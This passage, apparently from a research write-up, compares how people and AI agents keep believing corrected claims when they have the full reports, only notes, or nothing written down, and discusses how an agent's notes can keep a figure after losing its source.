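| Only notes taken while reading | The reports are gone but the notes remain | The software clears the reports and keeps the notes |
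| Nothing written down | People answer from memory | A new session starts without the reports or notes |

If people make far fewer mistakes with the reports in front of them, much of a corrected claim's continued influence on them comes from memory. If agents make about as many mistakes with the full text as with notes, its influence on them has another cause. The last row has no close counterpart in an agent, because an agent that starts a new session without notes has neither the false claim nor the correction.

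People and agents may be most alike in the middle row. People can forget where they learned something and still believe it, and an agent can keep "isotropic_field: +17.3% accuracy" in its notes after losing the page it came from. A person may still recall, with some effort, that the figure came from an unreliable website, but an agent whose notes leave out the source can only search for the page again.
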